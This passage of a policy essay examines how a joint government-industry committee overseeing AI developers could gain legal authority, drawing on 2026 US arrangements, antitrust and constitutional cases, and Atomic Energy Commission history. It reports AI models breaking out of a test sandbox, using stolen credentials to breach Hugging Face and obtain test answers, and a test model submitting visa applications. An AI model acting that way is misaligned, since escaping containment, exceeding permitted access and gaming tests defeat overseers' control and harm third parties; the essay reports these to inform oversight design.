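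The organisation Nguyen proposes would give the public more of a voice than the accord does, but its members would set standards for a whole industry. They could, for example, require every developer to test for deception before using a model internally. Each developer would still decide whether a particular model should keep running after an ambiguous test result, unless the organisation also had the power to suspend models. Nguyen's proposal concentrates on standards and on how companies report serious incidents.

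### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. The name follows from his order that federal agencies say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", so the body deals with present-day AI as well as any AI that outperforms the best humans. According to The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* (2026), Trump said at the launch that it would coordinate the government's work on AI and keep the United States ahead, but did not say what powers it would have.

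The four leaders of the Super Intelligence Force are all government officials: Clayton, who chairs it, Andrew Ferguson, Scott Kupor, and Emil Michael, an undersecretary at the Pentagon. At their first official meeting, on 15 October, they adopted a charter that gave them until 12 February 2027, or 120 days, to work out how the government should handle AI (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). They did not discuss any new laws or rules at the meeting.

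The task force commissioned a report on the risks of AI from the President's Council of Advisers on Science and Technology. Gold (2026), in *White House's AI task force gets to work*, lists the report's three subjects as cybersecurity and critical infrastructure; biosecurity and technology with both civilian and military uses; and "model control and accountability". The last includes much of what a joint committee would decide. The council draws members from outside government, including from industry, so company leaders could influence the report. The task force will also "engage with" developers as it works, but neither arrangement gives a company a vote on what the task force does.

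Two of its projects could give officials more information. Clayton and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, will run a working group on the accord, giving the government at least a formal way to ask the six companies whether they are keeping their promises. Michael will build a system for developers to warn the government early about breaches, hacks, jailbreaks (ways of getting round a model's safeguards) and other problems. The task force's first case was an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. The task force's leaders told AI companies they would not tolerate "delayed notification" or "inadequate corrective action".

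The reporting system's usefulness will depend on what counts as a reportable problem. A visa application that a model should not have sent is fairly easy to recognise, but a suspicion like the one about Agent-4, which had not broken into anything, is harder to classify. If Michael's system covers only events like breaches, a company could comply fully without reporting such a suspicion. If it also covers unresolved doubts about a model's goals, officials could hear of those doubts early without sitting on a committee, which would weaken the main argument for giving officials seats.

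It is also unclear what would happen to a company that reported late. The warning to AI companies is stern, but the task force has announced no penalty. Its members answer to the President, who promised on the day of the accord never to "stifle" the technology.

### Testing models before release

Government testing gives officials more direct access to the models. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology, does this testing. According to EY, a consultancy, the administration announced on 5 May 2026 that several leading developers had agreed to give CAISI access to their models before release. The agreements are voluntary. CAISI can test a model and tell the developer what it found, but it doesn't license models, and the developer decides what to do about the results.

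A month later Trump signed an order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), that gave the central role to a different agency, the NSA. The NSA, the Treasury and the government's cybersecurity agency develop a classified benchmark of how good models are at hacking, and the NSA's director uses it to decide which models are "covered frontier models". The order mentions the Commerce Department only as one of the offices the others should consult, so CAISI, which already had agreements with developers, makes no decisions under it.

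A developer that takes part can ask whether a model still under development is likely to be covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners. The developer and the government then choose those partners together, who get early access so that they can strengthen the defences of important computer systems. heise's *Trump grants exclusive access to new AI before anyone else* jokingly describes the companies as "voluntold", meaning told to volunteer.

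The choice of partners is the closest the order comes to a joint decision. Officials and executives must agree on who sees a powerful model first, which affects both security and business. But the order has no voting rule or procedure for resolving disagreements. If the two sides can't agree, the developer can leave the voluntary framework.

Developers also helped design these arrangements. The order required the agencies to draw up the framework "with AI developers", and in early August the White House called executives in to discuss it, as CNA's *White House to host meeting on new AI review regime* (2026) reported. The administration had shelved an earlier draft of the order after White House officials and the industry objected that it could hold back innovation, EY notes. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google praised the final version, according to Fortune (2026). Companies can therefore shape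 a review system without a seat on any oversight body, although this influence does not amount to a vote.

The reviews have three weaknesses as a check on a superintelligence project. The order rules out any requirement for a licence or advance clearance, so officials who found something alarming during a review could not use it to stop the release. The benchmark measures skill at hacking, so officials could learn very little from a model's score about whether it had the goals its developer intended. The 30 days are counted back from a planned release, so a model that the developer plans to keep in-house never has to go through a review.

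An incident in July 2026 shows how much the last point matters. Two OpenAI models, the newly released GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger research system, broke out of a test environment and reached the internet (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They then used stolen credentials to get into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and obtained the answers to a test they were taking. Hugging Face found and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI linked it to its own testing.

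OpenAI said the stronger system was "an internal-only research prototype" that it had never intended to release, so the review process would have had no release date to count back from. After the incident, OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the prototype and restricted researchers' access to it. That seems sensible, but the company made the decision itself and could presumably reverse it. A joint committee with authority over internal use would have voted on whether to shut the prototype down, and would vote again before anyone turned it back on.

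### Restrictions without a committee

That same summer, officials showed they could stop a model without any of these bodies. Anthropic had to suspend its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models entirely for several weeks to comply with export controls, which limit the technology that can go to foreigners. Officials then found similar capabilities in GPT-5.6, and OpenAI had to delay its full launch and split it into tiers with restricted access. Nolan describes two months of restrictions and selective releases "with few rules or transparency", during the first two months of an order that disclaimed any mandatory licensing.

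These cases suggest that a government can control a developer without needing executives' votes. Officials decided, and two of the strongest AI companies in the world complied within weeks. Competition probably made it easier for the government to stop one company's model, as in Steven Veld's scenario, because American customers and agencies could still use OpenAI's models when Anthropic's were unavailable.

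The measures that Nolan describes also limited only access and rollout, and did not stop either company from using the models in its own research. That may be enough for a government worried about foreign hackers, but it would not stop a model from designing its successor. An order to stop internal research would be harder to enforce, because officials can easily see whether a product is on sale but would need people or instruments inside the company to see what its models are doing.

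Without a committee, such decisions leave little record to examine later. A company that doesn't know the standard cannot tell whether its next model will meet it, and the public cannot judge whether officials treated competitors alike. A joint committee would at least record a vote, though its records might be secret too. Public rules for all developers would address the problem more directly, without giving any company a vote.

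The people who build the models seem to want something of that sort. In late July more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed a statement, "Pacing the Frontier", to ask the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately slowing AI development if that becomes necessary. Experts told Nolan that no company can credibly slow down alone, because a less cautious rival would overtake it. Companies want neutral, government-backed rules that bind them all at once, with some way to verify compliance. A joint committee at one developer could vote to slow that developer down, but it could not bind competitors.

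### The bodies compared

The table below compares the arrangements on the four questions, with the fictional Oversight Committee in the last row. Most of the real arrangements either include executives or bind a developer, but not both.

| Arrangement | Who decides | What the decisions bind | Source of authority | Whom the decision-makers answer to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Homeland Security board, 2024–2025 | The Secretary, after advice from executives, officials and others | Nothing; the board only advised | Executive order | The President |
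| Accord of September 2026 | Each company, for itself | The company's own controls and audits, by promise only | A signed pledge | The company's board and shareholders |
| Super Intelligence Force | Officials | The task force's own work; no new rules for companies so far | The President's decision and a charter | The President |
| CAISI testing agreements | The developer, after CAISI's tests | Early access for testing, by consent | Voluntary agreements | The company's board and shareholders |
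| Reviews under the June 2026 order | The NSA director on which models are covered; the developer on taking part and on release | Access for up to 30 days, by consent | Executive order and a voluntary framework | The President for officials; the company's board for executives |
| Restrictions of mid-2026 | Officials | Access to particular models | Export controls, in Anthropic's case | The President |
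| Oversight Committee in *AI 2027* | Officials and executives, voting together | Internal use of models and, later, changes to the Spec | An amended defence contract | The President for officials; the company's board for executives |

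## Where a mixed committee could get its legal authority

To create a joint committee, the US government would have to adapt an existing legal tool or ask Congress for a new statute. The existing tools include a contract clause, a voluntary agreement under the Defense Production Act, and a special share in the company. The choice affects whether the committee could enforce its votes and who could sue it.

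### A clause in a government contract

A contract can give the committee authority quickly because neither Congress nor a court has to approve it first. The White House uses one in *AI 2027*. The developer agrees to let a committee decide certain matters, and in return it keeps its government work or gets something else it needs, such as protection from spies. The contract can cover anything both sides agree to, including the developer's internal use of its AI and changes to the Spec.

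A contract could give the committee its authority, but that authority would be hard to enforce. If the committee voted to shut down a model and the company kept running it, the government could withhold payment, claim damages or terminate the contract, but none of these would switch the model off. Officials could also ask a court to order the company to comply, but a fast-moving project could get a long way before the court ruled. The company would also have trouble holding the government to the contract, because contractors who sue the United States for breach can usually win only money.

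People outside the contract can seldom sue over it. A customer or rival harmed by a committee decision would have to show that the contract was meant to benefit them. The company's shareholders could sue its directors for giving away control of the business, but directors who did so to keep an important customer would have a reasonable defence.

The arrangement is also easy to end. Federal contracts normally let the government terminate them for its own convenience if it pays for the work already done, and the company can decline to renew. The two sides can also amend the clause in private. If the contract is classified, the public might never learn that the committee's powers had changed.

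### Agreements between competitors

A committee over a single developer should raise few antitrust problems, because a company that slows its own research is not making a deal with a competitor. A committee that includes rival chief executives, as the enlarged one in *AI 2027* does, faces more legal risk. American antitrust law forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and this could include an agreement to improve their products more slowly.

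Four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini made this argument in a federal court in California on 18 September 2026. They sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI on behalf of a proposed nationwide class of subscribers, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). Six days earlier, Dario Amodei of Anthropic had published an essay urging the industry to cooperate on slowing down. Musk, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all publicly responded favourably the same day. The plaintiffs call this an illegal agreement that reduces the value of their subscriptions.

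*Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs also trace the alleged coordination to "Pacing the Frontier", the July statement by AI company employees. They complain that the companies took a "shortcut" by agreeing among themselves. They do not object to a company deciding by itself to slow down for safety, or to companies asking the government for regulation or an antitrust exemption.

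The plaintiffs may find it difficult to prove that four executives who made similar public statements had agreed to anything. But if executives from four developers sat on a joint committee and voted to slow all four, the vote itself would be evidence of an agreement. These plaintiffs would apparently have no complaint if the committee voted to slow only one developer.

Amodei had foreseen the problem and wrote in his essay that the government could mediate talks between the companies, or at least "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", without taking part itself. Altman welcomed the idea of federal safety requirements but replied that "we do not believe we need to wait for an anti-trust exemption". The plaintiffs' lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, argued that leaving safety to private agreements between self-interested companies was itself dangerous. President Trump, whose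 administration would have to grant any waiver, rejected the calls for regulation and described efforts to limit AI as part of a "conspiracy".

Altman is right that companies can do a good deal without an exemption. Each can publish its safety tests or delay a model on its own. They need protection mainly for agreeing to stop together, because no company wants to stop while a rival continues.

Including officials on the committee would not automatically provide that protection. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), oil companies that had bought up surplus petrol to raise prices argued that federal officials had known and approved. The Supreme Court held that informal approval gave them no immunity, because Congress had set a procedure for obtaining it and the companies had not followed it.

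### Voluntary agreements under section 708

Congress has also created a way for companies to cooperate on national defence. Section 708 of the Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the President bring companies together to make "voluntary agreements". The first version gave participating companies broad antitrust immunity. According to the law firm White & Case (2020), the government approved 30 agreements within a year of the Act's passage, including some with makers of tanks, artillery shells and trucks. In 1975 Congress replaced the immunity with a defence that a company can raise in court.

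The present procedure, in the U.S. Code's *War and National Defense*, has several steps:

1. The President finds that conditions may pose a direct threat to the national defence. A Senate-confirmed official can then run the process, but must consult the Attorney General and the Federal Trade Commission at least ten days before approaching any company, and needs the Attorney General's approval to do so.
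2. The official issues rules for making and carrying out agreements, and publishes them at least 30 days before they take effect.
3. The companies develop the agreement at meetings that the official chairs, with the Attorney General and the Federal Trade Commission represented. The public gets seven days' notice and may attend unless the official closes the meeting, for example to protect secrets. Someone makes a verbatim transcript.
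4. The official certifies in writing that the agreement is necessary and sends a copy to Congress. The Attorney General must also find in writing that no arrangement less harmful to competition would reasonably achieve the purpose.

A company that relies on the defence has to prove that it followed the rules, that its actions were within the scope of the agreement, and that the government "actively supervised" the agreement. The defence fails if the other side shows that the company acted in order to violate antitrust law. So the President's signature on the September accord would not by itself protect the six signatories when they meet to update their safety standards. Section 708 also does not fit Amodei's suggestion that the government could stay out of the talks, because a federal employee must attend every meeting held to carry out an agreement.

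A committee created this way would have no real power to give orders. Companies join voluntarily, and section 708 gives participants no way to bind a company that refuses. Officials would have more power than a vote gives them, because the official in charge can change or terminate the agreement at any time after consulting the Attorney General, and the Attorney General can do the same. The companies lose their protection for anything they do afterwards. Otherwise, the agreement lasts five years, and the government can renew it.

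Section 708 leaves more room for lawsuits than a contract does. Subscribers could still bring an antitrust case and make the companies prove their defence. Anyone wrongly refused a transcript or other record of the agreement can ask the federal district court in Washington to order its release. The judge would review the refusal from scratch, and the government would have to justify it.

A slowdown may not qualify under section 708. Until 2009, the section covered agreements to help defend the country by developing preparedness programmes and expanding productive capacity, which a promise to build less would not easily have fit. Congress then shortened the purpose to helping "provide for the national defense". An agreement to pause dangerous research could meet that wording, but an Attorney General would have to put that conclusion in writing under a president who might disagree.

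The government most recently used section 708 for its older purpose. On 11 June 2026, Trump issued a memorandum (Federal Register, 2026) finding that bottlenecks in munitions production might threaten the national defence and delegating the section 708 authority to the Secretary of War. Officials told The Washington Times (2026) that this would let defence companies cooperate, in ways antitrust law might otherwise forbid, on goals such as producing missiles faster. An AI agreement could follow the same steps, though setting it up would probably take at least weeks.

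Section 708, unlike most of the Act, is permanent, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026). The other main powers lapsed in October and November 2025 and were due to expire again on 30 September 2026. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Authorizing Extensions* (2026), drafted as part of a stopgap spending bill, moved that date to 11 December. GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* reports that the stopgap became law in early September. In early December, therefore, the government was days away from losing the power to make companies give its orders priority, unless Congress acted again. If that power lapsed, officials could still arrange a voluntary agreement but would lose one of their main ways to pressure a developer that refused to join.

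A pending bill, which a House committee approved 41–0 in April, would extend the expiring powers to September 2031. It would also let the President set priorities only during a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). Under the bill, the President in *AI 2027* would probably have to declare an emergency before using the Act to move computing power to OpenBrain.

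### Shares and seats on the board

The government can also get a say in a company by owning part of it. The rights that come with the shares matter more than the size of the stake, as two deals from 2025 illustrate.

When Japan's Nippon Steel bought US Steel in June 2025, the federal government got a "golden share", a single share with special rights. US Steel needs the President's consent before it moves its headquarters out of Pittsburgh, cuts promised investments, or transfers production or jobs abroad. The President also appoints one director. In September 2025, the company dropped a plan to stop processing steel slabs at its plant in Granite City, Illinois, after the administration objected.

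The government's stake in Intel, the chipmaker, is much larger but gives it far less control. In August 2025 the government agreed to buy almost 10% of Intel's shares for $8.9 billion, most of it from grants already awarded to the company. It got no board seat and agreed to vote with the board on most matters. A government that wanted influence over a developer would therefore do better with one share with terms like US Steel's than with a 10% stake like the one in Intel.

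A golden share held by the government could require a developer to get consent before starting a training run or amending the Spec. The government could sue to enforce its rights as a shareholder, and other shareholders could sue if the directors neglected the company's interests, but the public could not sue on either ground. The arrangement would last until the government gave up the share or agreed to change its terms.

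Consent rights like those in the US Steel model mostly let the holder block changes, which would be a serious weakness for AI. In the *AI 2027* dispute over Agent-4, the dangerous choice was to keep using a model that was already running, and a veto over new projects would not have prevented that. The company's charter would have to require the developer to get fresh consent every month to keep using its strongest model.

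The government also needs something to bargain with. Nippon Steel needed federal approval to take over an American company, and Intel was waiting for grant money. A rich American developer might need neither, though it might want a defence contract or help with its data centres. Congress has started to take an interest in such deals. In June 2026 a Senate defence panel proposed guardrails for the Pentagon's direct investments, along with an oversight board and required briefings (Williams, 2026, *NDAA provisions would reshape Pentagon's use of ownership stakes in private companies*).

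Appointing directors is an older method with a discouraging record. Congress chartered the Union Pacific Railroad in 1862 to build the eastern part of the first transcontinental line, with help from federal loans and land. The President appointed two of its directors at first and, from 1864, five out of twenty. These government directors could not own the company's stock. They voted with the rest of the board, at least one of them sat on each standing committee, and they reported to the Secretary of the Interior.

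The government directors did not stop the Crédit Mobilier fraud. Insiders at the railroad owned a construction company called Crédit Mobilier and had it build the line at inflated prices, so they profited from money the railroad had raised with public help. One insider, Congressman Oakes Ames, sold shares in the construction company cheaply to other members of Congress. James Brooks, a congressman and government director, obtained some through his son-in-law. The House censured both men in 1873.

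The government directors had access to information and a quarter of the votes, but the other fifteen directors could outvote them. A seat on every committee also helps only if the person in it wants to find out what is going on, and Brooks had a financial reason not to.

Congress tried again in 1962 with the Communications Satellite Corporation, or Comsat, a private company that represented the United States in the new global satellite network. Of its fifteen directors, the President appointed three with the Senate's approval, telephone and telegraph companies elected six, and the other shareholders elected six. The presidential directors each had one vote, like the other directors, and no veto. The law did not specify how they should represent the public, or what they should do if the public's interest conflicted with the company's.

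Comsat had no scandal on the scale of Crédit Mobilier, but it moved far from its purpose. By the mid-1990s, it was selling films to hotel guests and owned Denver's professional basketball and ice hockey teams. Presidential appointees still held three of the fifteen board seats, too few to prevent this even if all three had objected.

These boards differ from a joint oversight committee, where officials would probably hold about half the seats and vote directly on safety decisions. They are better evidence against a more modest reform, in which the President adds a few directors to a developer's existing board. Those directors would learn more than an outside regulator, but they couldn't do much with that information without a veto or a duty to report to someone who had one.

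### A statute and the limits on private power

A statute could give a committee powers that no agreement can. Congress could let the committee order any developer to stop using a model, demand records, and fine companies that disobeyed. A developer could normally challenge an order in court, and Congress could give the same right to rivals, employees or the public. The committee would last until the law expired or Congress repealed it, although the President might still be able to replace its government members.

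The Constitution limits how far Congress can hand public power to private people. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let the producers of most of the country's coal, together with representatives of most of its miners, set working hours and wages for the whole industry. The Court objected that the law gave private competitors power over a minority of producers whose interests might conflict with their own.

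A committee that governed only one consenting developer would largely avoid this problem, since the developer's executives would be voting on their own company's business. The problem would return if the committee could bind other developers. If executives from OpenAI and Google could help outvote the officials on a rule for every developer, a small competitor would have much the same complaint as the outvoted coal producers.

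The Court has accepted private participation when officials make the final decision. Four years after *Carter Coal*, it upheld a new coal law under which boards of producers proposed prices and a government commission could approve, reject or change them. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), it upheld a similar arrangement by 6–3 for a fund that subsidises telephone and internet service. A private company calculates how much money the fund needs, which the Court found acceptable because the company only advises the Federal Communications Commission, and the Commission decides what carriers must pay.

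Congress could follow these cases by letting executives propose decisions and having officials make them. This design would be the most likely to survive a court challenge. But the executives would not have real votes, and the body would be closer to an independent regulator with well-informed advisers than to a joint committee.

Passenger rail offers a closer example of shared decision-making. In 2008 Congress told Amtrak, the national passenger railway, to develop performance standards jointly with the Federal Railroad Administration. The standards affected freight railroads, which own most of the track Amtrak uses, and they sued. A federal appeals court held that Amtrak was a private company and could not share in regulation. In 2015 the Supreme Court disagreed. It held that Amtrak was part of the government for this purpose, because the government owned most of its stock, the President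 appointed most of its board, and Congress set its goals and gave it money.

In 2016 the appeals court still objected that Amtrak was helping to regulate companies with which it competed for track. If Amtrak and the agency disagreed, an arbitrator could also impose Amtrak's preferred standards. In 2018 the court removed the arbitrator and let the rest of the scheme stand, because the agency could then refuse any standard it opposed.

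An AI company with private shareholders would have a weaker position than Amtrak. To be safe, a committee that regulated other developers would probably need a rule that no decision could take effect without the agreement of its government members. A simple majority would be riskier, because on a committee of five executives and four officials, the executives could pass a rule for their competitors against the wishes of every official.

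### When meetings have to be public

The Federal Advisory Committee Act applies when federal officials take collective advice from a committee that includes outsiders. The committee must file a charter, announce its meetings, generally hold them in public and keep detailed minutes. Its membership must be fairly balanced, and no special interest may influence it inappropriately. A group made up wholly of federal employees is exempt.

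The leading case on who counts as a member concerned an energy task force that President George W. Bush set up in 2001 under Vice President Dick Cheney. Bush named only officials to it, but two campaign groups, Judicial Watch and the Sierra Club, sued for its documents, alleging that energy executives had taken part as if they were members. Judge Randolph (2005), writing for the appeals court in *In re Cheney*, held that a presidential committee remains all-official even if outsiders influence it, as long as none of them has a vote or, where the committee works by consensus, a veto. The court found no sign that any executive had either, and ordered the case dismissed.

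FindLaw published a critique arguing that the ruling was in tension with Supreme Court cases that recognised non-voting members of committees. The test also gives officials an awkward incentive to withhold votes from executives. A committee can keep its meetings secret even if an executive attends every one and persuades everyone present, but it loses its exemption if the President gives that executive a vote.

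A joint oversight committee would fail the *Cheney* test because its executives would vote. But the Act covers committees that advise, and this one would make decisions. The federal rules in the eCFR's *Federal Advisory Committee Management* (2025) exclude a committee whose functions are mainly "operational", such as making or carrying out government policy, if a statute or presidential directive specifically authorises those functions. A committee authorised to shut down a model could therefore meet in private, even though one that only advised on the shutdown might have to meet in public.

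A committee based only on a contract is harder to classify because it might make operational decisions without a statute or presidential directive authorizing it to. Its creators could argue that it manages a company's business and does not advise the government, or the President could issue a directive to remove the doubt. The Director of National Intelligence can also exempt an advisory committee that the Director's office sets up or uses, after determining that it cannot comply for national security reasons.

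Congress could close these gaps by putting disclosure rules in a statute. Full public meetings would be a bad idea for a committee discussing model weights or a possible attack by a foreign state, but a law could require it to publish its membership and votes after a delay and give Congress complete records. Section 708 is a partial precedent because it exempts activities under an approved agreement from the advisory committee law but has its own requirements for notice, records and transcripts.

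### Officials who own shares

A separate federal criminal law, section 208 of Title 18, bars executive branch employees from taking a personal and substantial part in a particular matter that affects their own finances. The ban also covers matters that affect the finances of a spouse or minor child, an organisation the employee serves as a director, or a company with which the employee is negotiating for a job. It does not apply to the President or Vice President, and agencies can grant waivers in some cases.

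The restriction could affect many people when a committee votes on a leading AI developer. An official with a large holding in the developer, a rival or its chip supplier would normally have to sell the shares, get a waiver or stay out of the vote. If two of four officials had to step aside, five executives and two officials would be left to vote, and decisions about a national project could depend on who had sold their shares in time. An official who joined the developer's own board would also need a waiver, or an exception written by Congress, because the law would then treat the developer's financial interests as the official's own.

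The executives could keep far larger stakes and still vote if they remained private citizens. They might not be able to remain private citizens if a statute gave them lasting power over other companies. People who exercise significant federal authority in a continuing position generally have to be officers of the United States, appointed as the Constitution prescribes. Section 208 would apply to the executives as officers, so a chief executive with billions of dollars in company stock could not vote on whether to suspend the company's best model.

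The Defense Production Act already allows the President to create a reserve of industry executives who can enter government service when national defence requires it. An AI executive who joined this way could bring technical knowledge to the committee without holding a private seat on it. But conflict-of-interest law would require the executive to give up any shares in their company or obtain a waiver before voting on matters that affect it, and a waiver would leave the conflict in place.

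## The Atomic Energy Commission as promoter and regulator

An official on a joint committee could have a conflict of interest even without owning shares, because the job would require both making the AI project succeed and keeping it safe. In 1954, Congress gave the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) the same two jobs for nuclear power, then separated them twenty years later. Company executives had no vote on the AEC, so its record helps distinguish problems caused by a double mission from those caused by industry votes.

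### The Interim Committee of 1945

An earlier atomic body, the Interim Committee, had a more mixed membership. Secretary of War Henry Stimson set up this temporary group in May 1945, about two months before the first atomic test, to advise on wartime secrecy, publicity, and postwar research and legislation. It had eight members and was chaired by Stimson, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Interim Committee* (2014). Vannevar Bush, James Conant and Karl Compton were leaders of wartime science, and James Byrnes represented President Truman. William Clayton, an assistant secretary of state, had made his fortune trading cotton, and Stimson's deputy, George Harrison, was president of an insurance company. Four physicists, including J. Robert Oppenheimer and Enrico Fermi, formed a separate Scientific Panel.

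The members also consulted industrialists. According to a history published by OSTI, the Energy Department's technical information office, this meeting confirmed their view that the United States was three to ten years ahead of the Soviet Union in bomb production plants. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb four years later.

On 1 June the committee recommended using the bomb against Japan as soon as possible and without warning, on a war plant surrounded by workers' homes. Arthur Compton, one of the four physicists, said this had seemed "a foregone conclusion" from the beginning. General Leslie Groves, who ran the bomb project, said the committee existed less to give advice than to show the public and foreign leaders that the military had not decided alone. Groves may have underrated the civilians, but his staff had drawn up a list of target cities by 10 May, one day after the committee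 first met.

The Interim Committee could only advise, so it was not a joint committee in the sense used here. But it shows that a mixed committee can be useful to a government even if it changes nothing, because respected outsiders share responsibility for the decision. The White House in *AI 2027* gets a similar benefit from announcing its committee.

### An agency that owned the technology

The Interim Committee disbanded after Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. The Congressional Research Service's *9/11 Commission Recommendations* recounts that soldiers, civilians and commercial interests had fought over who should control atomic energy. The Act gave control to a civilian Atomic Energy Commission (AEC). The President appointed its five members for five-year terms, with the Senate's approval, and they decided by majority vote. The AEC owned the plants that made bomb components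 and all the country's fissile material, the uranium and plutonium that can sustain a chain reaction.

Companies and universities did most of the AEC's work. General Electric ran the plutonium plant at Hanford, Union Carbide ran Oak Ridge, and the University of California ran the weapons laboratory at Los Alamos. *Containing the Atom* (Walker, 1992) reports that in 1952 the AEC had about 6,700 employees and its contractors had about 135,000. The people who knew the plants best therefore mostly worked for contractors, as they would in a national AI project. But the government owned the buildings and the nuclear material, so a contractor that left after a dispute with the AEC could not take them.

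In 1954 Congress opened nuclear technology to private companies. According to Walker and Wellock (2010), in *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009*, it acted mainly out of fear of falling behind the British and especially the Soviets, not because the country urgently needed the electricity. Thomas Murray, an AEC commissioner, had warned the year before that countries short of energy might side with the Soviet Union if it won the "nuclear power race." The new Act told the AEC to encourage a private nuclear industry, write its safety rules and license its reactors, while continuing to make weapons. Walker and Wellock, both historians at the agency's successor, conclude that these duties proved incompatible.

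Electricity companies were in no hurry to build reactors, because they cost more than coal plants and nobody expected quick profits. In 1955 the AEC offered to do research for companies that built reactors, pay for some of the research they did themselves, and lend them fuel without charge for seven years. Some members of Congress wanted the government to build the reactors itself, and a 1956 bill that would have ordered the AEC to build six reactors narrowly failed. The commissioners needed private companies to build reactors, and strict rules might have scared them off. Commissioner Willard Libby worried in 1955 that nuclear power would be "killed aborning by unnecessary regulation".

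### The Fermi reactor

In January 1956 the Power Reactor Development Company, a group of utilities led by Detroit Edison, applied to build a reactor on the shore of Lake Erie, roughly 30 miles from both Detroit and Toledo. The plant, later named after Enrico Fermi, was a fast breeder, a reactor that converts uranium that cannot serve as fuel into plutonium that can. It would make about 1.2 times as much fuel as it used. Engineers had far less experience with breeders than with the water-cooled reactors in earlier applications. The project was also the first submitted under the AEC's new incentive scheme.

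A company needed two approvals, a permit to build a reactor and later a licence to run it. Before the commissioners voted on either, the application went to the AEC's staff and to the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of part-time outside experts. The panel reported that there was not enough information to be sure the reactor could run at that site "without public hazard". It also doubted that the company could answer its questions on schedule, and urged the AEC to do more experiments with breeder reactors.

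The report was internal, and Congress learned of it almost by accident. In June 1956 AEC chairman Lewis Strauss was trying to convince a House committee that private industry was making progress. He mentioned that the company would break ground on 8 August and that he planned to attend. The AEC had not yet decided whether to grant the permit. The next day Murray, who was asking the same committee for research money, revealed what the safety advisers had concluded.

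The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy (JCAE), the House and Senate committee that oversaw the AEC, asked for the report. The AEC would supply it only if the members kept it confidential, and they refused. When Michigan's governor asked for a copy, the AEC turned him down because the report was an internal document.

The AEC's staff were more optimistic than the outside advisers because the company had promised to run tests that would answer their questions. On 2 August the commissioners voted 3–1 to approve the permit, and added the word "conditional" to it. Harold Vance, who voted for it, conceded that the commissioners were doing something they "ordinarily would not do". But he thought that the chances of resolving the safety questions were very good, and that waiting for the answers might delay "a very important program".

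Vance's argument was reasonable up to a point, since the permit covered only construction and a reactor without fuel cannot melt. But a delay would have been immediately obvious to everyone, while the danger was uncertain and years away. Walker and Wellock observe that AEC officials found it easier to assume that safety problems would be solved than that reactors would be built. An AI committee would face the same temptation if a pause meant losing a visible lead to avoid a danger that the safety staff could not prove.

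Murray, who had given the speech about the nuclear power race, cast the only opposing vote. He believed in the race but still thought this reactor could wait.

### The 1957 reforms

The JCAE's chairman, Senator Clinton Anderson, asked his staff whether separate agencies should promote and regulate nuclear power. They advised against a split for the time being, mainly because a purely regulatory agency would struggle to recruit enough qualified people. Anderson instead proposed to make the advisory panel permanent by law, publish its reports on licence applications, and require a public hearing on every reactor.

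The AEC opposed all three changes, so Anderson attached them to the Price-Anderson bill, which the agency badly wanted. Private insurers would cover a reactor for up to $60 million, far more than they offered any other industry but probably too little for a serious accident. General Electric warned that it would stop work on a plant in Illinois unless the government helped. The act, passed in August 1957, added $500 million of government cover per accident, and the AEC accepted the reforms to get the bill passed.

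Publishing the reports gave the advisers influence without giving them a vote. The commissioners could still overrule them, but had to do so publicly. An AI committee could adopt a similar rule and send Congress its safety staff's written objections before each vote, with secret technical details removed. Under such a rule, Congress in *AI 2027* would have learned of the doubts about Agent-4 without a whistleblower. Advisers might write more guardedly knowing outsiders would read their reports, but that seems a smaller problem than letting the committee decide who hears bad news.

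### What the Supreme Court decided

Three labour unions, including the car workers' union, challenged the Fermi permit. The AEC held long hearings and kept the permit in force. In 1960 a federal appeals court set the permit aside, holding that the AEC had to find the reactor safe to operate before letting anyone build it.

The U.S. Supreme Court reversed that decision 7–2 in *Power Reactor Development Co. v. International Union* (1961). Justice William Brennan wrote that Congress had intended a step-by-step process. At the first step, the AEC needed reasonable assurance that a reactor of this general type could operate safely at the site, but it could leave the definitive safety finding until the company applied for an operating licence. Reactor technology was changing quickly, and engineers might solve some of the problems during construction.

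The unions feared that the AEC would never refuse a licence for a finished reactor on which a company had spent heavily. Brennan replied that the AEC had no authority to take the investment into account, that the company was building at its own risk, and that the Court would not assume the agency would break the law.

Justice William Douglas, joined by Justice Hugo Black, was not reassured. Douglas wrote that once a company had spent millions, "the momentum is on the side of the applicant." He added that the pressure would come from more than the company's money, because "No agency wants to be the architect of a 'white elephant.'"

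Brennan addressed the company's investment but not the agency's pride. An AI committee that had approved an expensive training run would be just as reluctant to reject the finished model.

Two-step approval also offers less protection with AI than it did with reactors, because a model can do harm before anyone approves it for use, while an unfinished reactor is only a building site. The OpenAI prototype that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 was still in testing. An AI committee would therefore need checkpoints during training and strict limits on what a model could access during testing.

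### The partial meltdown

The Fermi reactor started up in 1963. On 5 October 1966, as operators were raising its power, fuel in two assemblies overheated and partly melted.

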